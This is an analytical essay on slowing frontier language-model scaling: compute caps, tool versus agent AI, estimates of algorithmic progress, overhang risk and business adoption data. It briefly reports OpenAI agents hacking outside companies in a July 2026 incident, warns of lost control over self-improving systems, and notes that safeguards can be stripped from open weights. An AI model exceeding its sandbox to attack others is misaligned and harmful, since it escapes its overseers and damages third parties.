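# Slowing the scaling of frontier language models while keeping the economic gains of AI

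## The claim and the five premises it rests on

A large language model is a neural network with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. A developer trains it on very large amounts of text, then trains it further to follow instructions, reason and use software. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Developers have made the models more capable largely by scaling them, which means using more computation to train them, with more data and usually more adjustable numbers. Some researchers and campaigners want to slow or stop the scaling of frontier models, the most capable general models of the day. They argue that the world would still get most of the economic benefit of AI from existing models, from narrow systems that serve a single domain, and from AI that works on other principles. They also expect this to lower catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of mass death, of a lasting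 loss of human control over AI, or of harm on that scale through misuse.

### How scaling works, and why it attracts both hope and fear

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build a frontier model. They first collect and clean training data from across the internet. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, a neural network processes billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the network's numbers, called "weights", to reduce its errors. In post-training, developers reward outputs that people prefer or that an automatic check confirms are correct, and penalise the others. They then add software around the model, such as web access, content filters and "scaffolding" that lets it plan and act over many steps. A leading system now costs hundreds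 of millions of dollars to develop from scratch.

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) estimated that training models such as GPT-4 takes 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. If everyone on Earth did one calculation every five seconds, that would take around a billion years. For a fixed design, he explains, extra training compute reliably improves performance on well-defined measures, but it is much harder to foresee which new abilities will come with the improvement. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to generate text accurately, and the model also gained many abilities that its trainers had neither predicted nor intended.

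More training compute is only one way to make a system stronger. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, achieves the same capability with less compute. More inference compute, which a model uses each time it runs, can also improve performance by letting the model work through intermediate steps before it answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and inference compute, and less from size alone.

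People hope for and fear the same abilities in AI. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* reports that OpenAI has released 722 manuscripts claiming solutions to 377 open questions in mathematics, and a technology that can do this might also speed up medicine or engineering. But a system that writes working code can also help write malware, and one that summarises scientific papers might help someone plan an attack. Scaling improves these abilities together. A model that can do a scientist's work on new drugs may also be able to do a scientist's work on the next model, and Meta's chief AI officer has warned that people could lose control of systems that improve themselves, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

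### Four policies that share the name "slowdown"

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes between progress on safety, the ability to evaluate risk, and "capability restraint", which is the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it. "Slowdown" is the everyday word for such restraint. It covers at least four policies, and people who support one may oppose another.

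A *slower pace* means that developers still build stronger models, but with longer gaps between them and more checks along the way. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked AI companies for this in September 2026.

A *cap on training compute*, which Aguirre favours, forbids any training run that uses more than a fixed number of operations. Inspectors can count chips and operations, so a cap is easier to check than most rules about software. However, it limits only compute, so developers can still build stronger models under the cap as algorithms improve.

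A *capability ceiling* bars any system from exceeding a stated level of ability, however its developer builds it. Common Dreams quoted the congresswoman Yassamin Ansari, who wants Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence". The ban is a ceiling, set at the level of AI that far surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. The pause is a separate policy and could end while the ceiling stayed in force. Developers could not use better algorithms to get around a ceiling, but regulators would have to measure ability reliably, preferably before a system is finished.

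*Redirection* moves money, researchers and compute to other work, usually to other kinds of AI. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column, proposes a variant that keeps the same models. Each frontier developer would commit at least 75 percent of its computing power to serving businesses, researchers and the public. The column puts the current share at under 40 percent, an estimate for which it gives no source. It presents the proposal as an alternative to pacing, but development would slow at first because research and training would fall from about 60 percent of computing power to 25 percent. A company could restore the original amount of computing power for research and training by multiplying its total by 2.4, so the slowdown would last only until it had added that capacity.

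### The five premises

The argument for a slowdown that costs little has five parts, and each can fail without the others.

1. Much of the economic gain from AI needs no stronger frontier model.
2. Other kinds of AI can supply much of what further scaling would have supplied.
3. Those other kinds carry less catastrophic risk.
4. The safety gained is worth the output lost.
5. The slowdown would hold.

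Premise 1 is a claim about diffusion, the spread of an existing technology through firms and its absorption into how they work. Mint contrasts unreleased models, which are producing hundreds of mathematics papers, with the columnist's bank, which still has no chatbot that can sort out a funds transfer. It adds that mainstream businesses adopt AI slowly and use modest versions of it. If firms lag that far behind, existing models can still provide years of gains. The same column describes a joint venture in which Anthropic places its own engineers inside non-technology companies. If that works, firms will catch up sooner, and the unused gains from existing models will run out sooner.

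Advocates often conflate two conclusions, that scaling could be delayed at little cost and that it could be replaced at little cost. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that further scaling would add half a percentage point a year to economic growth. A two-year halt would then leave output about 1 percent lower at its end than it would otherwise have been. Some of that loss might be recovered quickly through what the literature calls an overhang, which is progress that accumulates during a pause and arrives once it ends. A low-cost delay makes sense only if existing models keep the yearly loss small (premise 1), the safety gained is worth the 1 percent of output (premise 4), and the halt lasts the full two years (premise 5). It doesn't require a replacement for scaling, because scaling resumes after the halt. Whether a replacement would be safer matters only if the pause causes a surge of investment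 in one.

If the halt lasts twenty years, output on the same assumption ends up about 10 percent lower, and the gap is still widening. Existing models cannot keep closing it, because firms will eventually have put them to every profitable use. A halt this long therefore depends on premise 2. If other kinds of AI replaced four fifths of the missing growth, the gap after twenty years would be about 2 percent. Premise 3 has to hold as well, because if these substitutes were as dangerous as the models they replaced, the world would have lost output without gaining safety. The comparison of safety with output would also cover decades, as would the agreement, so a lasting substitution needs all five premises.

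Premises 2 and 3 are also in tension, because the more completely an alternative does the work of a stronger general model, the more likely it is to share the properties that made people afraid of that model. Advocates of substitution have to find AI that is similar enough to the general model to be useful but different enough to be safe, and most of the technical dispute is over whether such AI is possible.

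The case for a delay can survive the failure of premise 1, because someone who thinks catastrophe likely may accept a large loss of output to avoid it. Defending an expensive slowdown is a respectable position, but it differs from the claim examined here. If premise 5 fails, the case for a delay fails too. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks that getting companies and countries to slow down could be harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War.

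### From "tool AI" to *Keep the Future Human*

The idea is older than large language models and did not begin as an argument for slowing anything. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) assessed the charity for GiveWell, which advises donors on where to give. The Singularity Institute wanted to develop a theory for "Friendly" AI, a superhuman agent whose goals would match human ones. Karnofsky thought this reckless. Even if 100 of the world's best experts had checked the proof of friendliness, he put the probability of a disastrous outcome above 90 percent, because complex plans without feedback usually fail.

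Karnofsky proposed building tools instead of agents. By his definition, a tool calculates which action would maximise some parameter, given an existing data set, and summarises the calculation for a person. An agent does the same calculation but then executes the action. Wherever programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave out the execution. Karnofsky expected this to work even for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system competent across the full range of human intellectual work. He called tool mode the natural default because nearly all software already ran that way.

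*Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, from the institute's side, renamed the proposal a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle". The name is disputed, because Karnofsky had taken care to distinguish his tool from the "oracle" of earlier discussions, a system with a drive of its own that people hope to keep confined. He also considered the objection that teams in a race for power will build agents anyway because agents are quicker. He replied that such teams would ignore a theory of friendliness too, so the remedy is security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents. That answer is fair as far as it goes, but it makes the argument depend on premise 5.

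Seven years later, K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) made an economic argument for the idea. People value AI for the services it performs, such as translating a text or designing a spacecraft, and no single service requires every competence at once. A large pool of services, including one that develops new services, could therefore provide general ability. In his model case, a superhuman translator might draw on deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but its task would still start with one text and end with another. Drexler argued that a single self-modifying AGI agent would offer "no compelling value" in such a world.

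Drexler's report supports premises 2 and 3, so advocates of a slowdown have reason to cite it, but Drexler did not call for one. He expected automating AI research to speed up progress, and he recommended guidelines that would improve safety without impeding competitive development. He also conceded that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, that powerful services would make agents easier to build, and that someone would probably build them unless actively prevented.

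Karl von Wendt combined the technical idea with the demand for a halt in *We don't need AGI for an amazing future*, an essay on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. He had signed the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause but thought six months far too short. He wanted development to turn towards powerful narrow AI until someone could prove that a self-improving AGI would serve human values. He argued that specialised machines had built the modern world, and that a program such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, does not need a model of the world that includes itself and so has no basis for seeking power. He granted that many narrow systems might cost more than one general system and might never match it, and that together they could come to resemble the AGI he wanted to avoid.

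Aguirre's March 2025 essay, *Keep The Future Human*, has the most complete version. It argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and proposes laws to keep AI short of that combination. Its chapter *Engineering the future* claims that "we may lose surprisingly little" by doing so. Aguirre gives several reasons. People have barely begun to use existing systems, and some of the most capable systems are narrow. Medicine already has researchers who would put better tools to good use. Companies that could no longer make models bigger would improve and specialise smaller ones instead.

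Aguirre puts no number on "surprisingly little", and he admits that cures for disease would take longer, which he calls "a real cost". He argues that waiting is the safer error because almost everyone will still get to enjoy the benefits later. This is plausible for a delay of two or three years, but over several decades it is not true of people who are old or ill now. He also thinks the tools are manageable as long as they stay comparable to "today's" most advanced systems, but he was writing in early 2025. Every year of scaling since then has raised the level of capability at which a halt would begin, and with it both the economic value and the risk already present.

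### Where a tool ends and an agent begins

All these proposals need a line between the AI they would keep and the AI they would restrict. "Tool AI" usually means AI that assists people who decide and act, and does not pursue goals on its own. An "agent" plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little or no human direction. Aguirre treats the two as ends of a spectrum. He counts a system as a tool only if people are centrally involved in what it does and its makers guarantee limits on anything it does by itself. The guarantee must include a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it.

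Karnofsky's own example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver is free to take another. If an engineer connects the same planner to the controls of a self-driving car, the system drives the route instead of displaying it, and the planner becomes part of an agent even though its calculation is the same as before. The difference is the connection to the controls, so even a very intelligent planner could be used either way.

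A coding assistant that runs its own tests is harder to classify. When a programmer asks for a feature, the assistant writes code, runs the tests, reads the error messages and edits the code, and it may repeat this dozens of times before anyone looks. Each run is an execution and brings in new data, whereas Karnofsky's tool takes its data as fixed. He did allow that a tool might have a small set of safe, predetermined actions for gathering data, and that people could stop reviewing particular steps once experience had shown that the steps worked. An assistant that runs tests in a sealed environment, for a programmer who decides what goes into the product, arguably fits within that allowance, but an assistant with permission to install software, use the network and release code does not.

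Sources disagree on whether coding assistants are tools or agents. Aguirre's table of AI types gives advanced coding assistants as an example of tool AI, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, among AI agents. A law that permitted tools and banned agents could therefore allow or forbid one of the main commercial uses of language models, depending on which classification the drafters used. The environment also has to be truly sealed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked outside companies in what Townhall calls the Hugging Face incident, after the company that hosts AI models. Aguirre demands a number to address this difficulty, and he hopes to meet that demand with mathematical proof, which in 2025 worked for quite short programs and simple properties.

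The third case is a model that ranks drug candidates for a chemist. It scores each molecule on a list by how well it should bind to a target in the body, then returns the list in order. The chemist chooses what to make and test. By Karnofsky's definition this is as clearly a tool as the route planner is, though here too a laboratory could let a robot synthesise the top ten and feed the results back. A tool can still be dangerous. A program that ranks molecules by toxicity would help a poisoner as well as a chemist. *Keep The Future Human* accepts this and gives chemical weapons as an example, since a capable and loyal system could replace the team of chemists that a criminal would otherwise have to find and pay. Sources also disagree about whether such a model is narrow. Aguirre lists AlphaFold as narrow AI, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts its successor, AlphaFold 3,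 as general-purpose, because researchers can adapt models of biological molecules to many tasks.

So the label depends heavily on what people connect to a model and what they permit it to do, and both can change after training. Language models make this change easy, because a model that can state the next step of a plan needs only some scaffolding to carry out that step and generate the next. A cap on training compute doesn't prevent this, so a policy that relies on the distinction has to regulate how people use models as well as how they build them.

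### The question of September 2026

The losses from a pause remained largely unmeasured. On 1 September 2026, Charlie_Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, asked readers of the EA Forum how much of the benefit of AI the world would lose per unit of time if it stopped or heavily slowed frontier training runs. He said he had seen no great analysis of the question, and he wanted estimates of lost growth in GDP and in capabilities over one year, five years and longer.

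The post is useful mainly for its list of what would still be allowed. Either the weights of the best models of the day, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra, would be open to everyone, or an open model would have matched them within a year. Each team could keep adjusting the models, using perhaps a hundredth of the original training compute per year. Teams could also improve the harnesses (the software through which a model uses tools and works on long tasks) and the interfaces that connect models to other programs. Firms could reorganise their work around AI, and engineers could make the data centres more efficient.

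The pause would still allow considerable development. A hundred teams, each at its full allowance, would together use as much compute every year as the original training run, but on separate adjustments rather than one larger model. Better harnesses also make a model more capable without further training. Much of the loss in GDP would therefore depend on how much firms could achieve with these adjustments and harnesses, and the loss in capabilities might be smaller than the word "pause" suggests. Open weights would spread the economic benefit widely, which helps premise 1. But Keep The Future Human warns that anyone who holds the weights can usually remove the safeguards, and any resulting misuse would reduce the safety gained from the pause.

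## What a slowdown would slow

A halt to large training runs would leave developers several other ways to improve AI, as Charlie_Guthmann's list of permitted work shows. How much progress slowed would depend on how much each of these contributes and which ones the rule covered.

### The sources of progress and the rules that reach them

Training compute is the easiest source of progress to measure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in its *Trends in AI* dashboard that the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of five each year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four to six. If the trend lasted until 2030, the largest models would use roughly 3,000 times today's training compute, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

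Training compute is growing partly because chips are improving, but mostly because spending is rising. The AI chip performance a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year since 2023, while the cost of training has risen about 3.5-fold a year. Together, these rates imply that training compute grows a little over fivefold a year.

Reinforcement learning after pre-training also uses training compute. A model attempts problems in mathematics or programming, a program checks the answers, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to repeat what produced the correct ones. Public data on this stage is too limited to establish a trend, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an informal post by the researcher Anson Ho. Inference compute, which is used after training, allows longer reasoning and repeated attempts at a problem.

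Algorithmic progress covers new network designs and training methods. Ho suspects that much of it is really better data, because developers have moved from raw web pages to text they filter heavily or generate with other models. The last source is scaffolding, the software around a model, which can also let several copies share a task.

Most proposals start with a cap on training compute. Aguirre adds a cap on how fast a system may run. *The Closing Window*, by Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds limits on research that raises general capabilities.

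| Source of progress | Cap on training compute | Cap on running speed | Limits on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger pre-training runs | Stops them above the cap | No effect | No effect |
| Reinforcement learning after pre-training | Stops it above the cap, if the count includes it | No effect | Slow new methods |
| Inference compute | No effect | Limits it | Slow new methods |
| Better algorithms and data | Little direct effect | No effect | Slow them |
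| Cheaper chips | Keeps them from producing larger runs | Keeps them from producing faster systems | No effect |
| Software around the model | No effect | Limits how many copies work together | Slow it, if the rule covers it |

A capability ceiling covers every row, if regulators can measure ability. A slower pace affects whatever the companies agree to space out. The effect of redirection depends on where the compute goes. The Townhall plan would move compute from both training and research experiments to serving customers, which would increase inference compute.

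### Aguirre's numbers

Aguirre would limit the total compute behind any model's output to 10²⁷ operations, and the speed of any system to 10²⁰ operations per second. Developers would have to report models above 10²⁵ operations or 10¹⁸ operations per second. No developer had trained a model as large as the first cap when he wrote. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, half that cap. At fivefold annual growth, a run twice as large would follow in about five months, so the cap would start to constrain developers almost at once.

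The speed limit is looser. Aguirre estimates that it roughly corresponds to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips working as one system, which would perform 10²⁷ operations in about four months. The limit would stop a vast collective of models from working on one problem at great speed, but it would probably not affect ordinary commercial use.

His counting rules matter as much as the numbers. A model's count includes pre-training, later adjustments, data preparation, and the training of any other model whose outputs went into that data. This covers distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs. If the larger model has already used the full 10²⁷ operations, any model distilled from it, however small, is over the limit. But trial models that people look at and discard do not count, so a company could run as many experiments as it could afford, each below the cap,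 and report only the model it kept. Companies find better algorithms through experiments, so this exemption could determine how much the cap slows progress.

### How much of the pace would remain

Suppose that training compute grows fivefold a year, and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. A developer then gains as much in a year as it would from using 15 times the compute with its old methods. Researchers call the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency "effective compute". If a rule froze training compute while algorithms kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would still triple each year.

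It would be misleading to compare 3 with 15 directly, because many measures of capability rise by roughly equal steps each time effective compute multiplies by a given factor. The comparison has to use logarithms:

ln 3 / ln 15 = 1.10 / 2.71 ≈ 0.41

If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, freezing compute would leave progress at about 41 percent of its former pace. An advance that used to take one year would take about two and a half, and a two-year freeze would leave developers about 14 months behind where they would otherwise have been. If algorithms instead improve sixfold a year, the remaining share is ln 6 / ln 30, or about 53 percent.

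The growth rate of compute makes little difference to this result. If compute grows fourfold a year, the remainder is 44 percent, and if it grows sixfold, the remainder is 38 percent. The rate of algorithmic progress matters much more, and nobody knows it well. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, based on 231 language models, that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months (95 percent interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues placed many tests on a single scale and found faster progress, about sixfold a year according to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). Amodei guessed about fourfold a year in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

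Ho now guesses tenfold once post-training is included, but admits his guess changes from day to day. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* has the highest figures. It tracks the least compute anyone has yet needed to reach each level of ability. The table also includes an estimate from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). The last column assumes fivefold growth in compute before the freeze.

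| Estimate | Algorithmic progress per year | Pace left after a freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7× (1.8× to 6.3×) | 38% (27% to 53%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× (1.9× to 37×) | 44% (29% to 69%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 53% |
| Epoch AI, Ho's guess | 10× (2× to 50×) | 59% (30% to 71%) |
| MIRI | 16× to 60× | 63% to 72% |

Part of the disagreement arises because some estimates measure the compute needed to reproduce a known ability, while others measure what it takes to reach a new one first. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that technical progress has its largest effects below the frontier. At the frontier, it attributes a factor of nearly 5,000 to compute and only 7.5 to algorithms that all developers share, so shared algorithms account for about 19 percent of the combined gain in logarithmic terms. That share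 excludes companies' private methods, which can change the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of up to 61.

### Why less might remain

The example assumes that algorithms would go on improving at the old rate after compute stopped growing. Whitfill and colleagues built a model without that assumption. They measure capability by "time horizon", the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes half the time. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their model the time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms (A) improve according to

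dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here E is the compute that researchers spend on experiments, λ measures how much those experiments yield, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as ideas accumulate. In the long run, algorithms can keep improving at a steady rate only if experimental compute keeps growing. If all research compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast.

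The effect is slightly smaller when the equation includes researchers' labour. If staff numbers keep rising by 1.6 times a year, halving the growth of compute reduces the pace of progress by about 45 percent. Because the equation is linear in compute growth, stopping that growth altogether would reduce the pace by about 90 percent in the long run, although algorithmic progress would take some time to slow down.

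Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share their algorithms but differ in compute. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with compute in nearly a straight line over about four orders of magnitude. It levelled off somewhat at the top of that range, and the researchers do not call the result decisive. They then applied their forecasting model to OpenAI's spending forecast, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In the resulting projection, agents reach month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and the delay is seven years if they must succeed 80 percent of the time.

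Some evidence suggests the link is less strict. Ho observes that capabilities improved in the year before his post without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time-horizon measure, predicted that limits on compute would slow the trend only "somewhat", because developers would invest more in algorithms.

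The two calculations also apply to different rules. A cap like Aguirre's, which applies to single training runs and exempts discarded trials, would let experimental compute keep growing, so something like 41 percent is plausible. The figure of a tenth is for a freeze on all the compute developers use for research.

Even a tight limit on experiments might not stop new ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them under a limit of either the compute used to train GPT-2 or eight H100 chips. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine, or one 25-millionth of Aguirre's cap. But Barnett counted only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts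 and much of the later testing at scale. Among the improvements that needed substantial compute, the amount needed has also grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

Ideas that take little compute to find may still need a lot of it to deliver their full benefit. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that earlier research had found for 2012 to 2023. They removed modern improvements from a small transformer, one at a time and in combination, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest came from two changes that help large models more than small ones. The transformer replaced the LSTM, an older design that reads text step by step, and developers found a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Together, these changes made up 88 percent of the gain the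 researchers could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

If 88 percent of algorithmic progress disappeared when compute stopped growing, the 41 percent in the example would shrink to about 5 percent. The actual drop would be smaller, because a discovery like the transformer also improves models at a fixed scale. The experiments also used at most 10¹⁸ operations, and the researchers extrapolated the results to 10²³. Still, the finding suggests that measured rates of algorithmic progress include some gains that came from scaling.

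### Why more might remain

During a freeze on training, companies could still use more compute for reasoning when they run their models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the cost of running open models at a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year. Falling chip prices raise that factor to about 4.5, so a company with a constant budget could buy about 20 times as much reasoning after two years. This gain cannot be added to the 41 percent because nobody has a reliable way to convert inference compute into training compute, but it could be large for problems whose answers a program can check.

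Distillation further reduces the compute needed for that reasoning. Ho cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities and took 3 percent of the compute to train. A distilled model usually gets its abilities from the model it is trained to imitate, so distillation spreads existing abilities more than it advances the frontier. To go beyond those abilities, developers can have a strong model generate many solutions and train the next model on the correct ones. Aguirre's rules would require them to add the first model's training compute to the second model's total.

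AI systems might also take over part of the research. Whitfill and colleagues exclude this possibility because compute is the bottleneck in their main model, so extra labour, human or AI, cannot speed up algorithmic progress. If they are wrong, better algorithms would produce better AI researchers, who would find still better algorithms on the same chips, and progress could accelerate during a freeze. The dependence on scale that Gundlach and colleagues found makes this less likely, though Ho considers the evidence shaky.

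A cap on single training runs would probably leave between a third and two thirds of the pace of technical progress, and a freeze on all research compute would leave much less. These shares don't measure economic gains. Ali Merali used experiments with workers to estimate separately how much of AI's productivity gains come from compute and how much from algorithms.

### Would the delayed progress arrive all at once?

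Critics of a pause object that it creates an overhang. While the rule held, chips would get cheaper, data centres would grow, and researchers would collect ideas they could not try at full scale. Once the rule ended, a developer could combine all of this in one enormous training run. Society would then face a sudden jump in capability without having had the chance to learn from the models in between.

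The worked example gives a rough size for the jump. Algorithms improve ninefold during a two-year freeze. If companies keep acquiring chips as before, a developer can multiply its training compute by 25 when the freeze ends, which puts it back where it would have been without the freeze. About 14 months of ordinary progress would arrive in the time that a single training run takes. If companies stop expanding, only the improvement in chips accumulates, and the developer can multiply its compute by 2.2, which is equivalent to about three and a half months of progress.

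Investment would depend partly on demand for existing models. Firms that use those models widely need chips to run them, and most data centres that serve customers can also train models. So the better premise 1 holds, the more compute would be ready when the pause ended. Regulators could reduce the resulting jump in training compute by raising the cap in stages. Even the full jump would put developers no further ahead than they would have been without a pause, and safety research would have had two years to advance.

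A researcher who looked for overhangs in the histories of other technologies found them uncommon. Land speed records showed the pattern in part, but the jump did not last, and few people had ever worked on the problem. The disputed case is the interwar navies. A treaty among the naval powers almost stopped battleship construction until it lapsed in 1936. The United States had seven large aircraft carriers when it entered the Second World War and built 27 more during it. Those who see an overhang here add that engineers had spent the treaty years improving aircraft, which made the new carriers far more effective.

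Sceptics reply that the United States built carriers because it was fighting Japan, and would have done so without any treaty. The figures for total tonnage seem to show a jump for the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but they mix warships with auxiliary vessels and in places appear to be wrong by a factor of ten. The case is of little use for estimating the size of an overhang. The treaty does resemble a cap on training compute in one respect, since it restricted one kind of ship while a related technology kept improving. The lack of other precedents is only weak evidence that a jump would not happen, since countries have rarely paused an important technology together.

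### How a fixed cap wears out

A cap fixed at 10²⁷ operations would still allow stronger models every year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect lets more people reach a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect lets everyone get better results for the same money. Without a cap, the biggest spenders stay ahead because they also benefit from cheaper training. They usually discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones, and can use their lead to build defences before others catch up.

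A cap would weaken that advantage, because the leaders could not exceed it while more and more developers could afford to reach it. If algorithms improved threefold a year, after five years 10²⁷ operations would achieve what would take 2.4 × 10²⁹ today.

To keep capability constant, regulators would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year. After about four years the limit would reach 10²⁵ operations, the level at which Aguirre now asks only for a report. With tenfold annual progress this would take two years, and with sixtyfold progress little more than one. The high estimates are the relevant ones here because they measure how fast the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability falls. Progress might slow during a freeze, however, since developers would have no new, stronger models to distil.

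Aguirre acknowledges that a compute limit would not be useful for long if the most capable systems followed the trend in image recognition, where the compute needed for a given performance had fallen 2.5-fold a year. He would let an international agency lower the limit. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably also need limits on research. Otherwise, developers could eventually train dangerous models on clusters too small to monitor, and perhaps one day on a single consumer graphics chip.

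Barnett wants those limits to apply only to research that increases general capabilities. That research would be hard to separate from other research, because a method that makes a forbidden model cheaper to train often makes a permitted model cheaper or better too. Stricter limits would make the cap last longer, but existing models would improve less during that time.

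## Economic gains with and without stronger models

A cap that halved the pace of technical progress could slow the growth in what people produce with AI by less than half, because part of that growth comes from firms starting to use existing models or using them for more of their work, which the cap would not affect. The rest comes from new models that do the same work better or faster. Premise 1 is a claim about the proportion between these two sources of growth. Surveys provide some evidence of how far existing models have spread, as do randomised experiments of what a better model adds.

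### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks part of a sample of about 1.2 million businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Each business gets the question every 12 weeks for a year. Only about a tenth replied between November 2025 and February 2026, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026).

The Bureau changed its question in mid-November 2025, so figures from before and after aren't directly comparable. It used to ask about AI used "in producing goods or services". It now asks about AI used in any business function, which also covers an office manager who drafts emails with a chatbot. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reports that among firms with at least 250 employees, about 12 percent answered yes to the old question in September 2025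 and about 30 percent answered yes to the new one by February 2026. Most of that increase probably comes from the new wording.

Adoption has also grown under the new wording, from 17.3 percent of all firms in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to Census data charted by the consultancy Kent Applied in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Two thirds of the rise came after the beginning of May, when the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the rate at 19.8 percent. The increase exceeded firms' plans in April, which implied a rate of about 22 percent by the autumn, as Bonney and colleagues report. In the first half of 2025, by contrast, adoption had matched firms' plans, according to a Federal Reserve (2026) note. On 19 October 2026 the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in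 the question to comply with an executive order, so later results may not be comparable.

Among firms that use AI, 57 percent use it in only one to three business functions, most often in sales and marketing and least often in production, distribution and sourcing. The Census figure gives every firm equal weight, regardless of size. When *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* weights firms by employment, the share using AI last winter rises from 18 to 32 percent.

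Large companies are also adopting AI agents faster than smaller ones. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 40 percent of respondents from organisations with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent. The share of all respondents who saw any effect on earnings before interest and tax was also unchanged, at 37 percent. The survey drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June, according to the trade publication IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, and the proportion scaling agents in any single function was low, at 12 percent in IT, 10 percent in software engineering and 3 percent in manufacturing. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, and its respondents may be keener on it than average, so the contrast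 between large and small organisations is more useful than the percentages themselves.

Estimates of AI adoption can vary widely with the sample. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its training programme for small businesses and found that 86 percent used AI, as The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports. In Willison's chart of the Census data, the figure for firms with one to four employees is 23.3 percent. Owners who sought out a business course are not typical. Even among them, only 15 percent had fully integrated AI into their core operations.

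### How much work AI does

Hours of use measure the spread of AI better than a count of the firms that use it. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, summarises a quarterly survey of American workers aged 18 to 64 that the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the share of employed adults who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2 to 39.2 percent. Over roughly the same period, the share of all working hours spent using it rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent, and the share of hours it saved rose from 1.6 to 2.2 percent.

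A saving of 2.2 percent is about 53 minutes in a 40-hour week, averaged over users and non-users. The figure relies on workers' own estimates. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming asked users how many more hours they would have needed without AI, with answer options from less than one hour to more than four. The share of hours worked with AI is also uncertain. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* puts it between 1.3 and 5.4 percent for late 2024.

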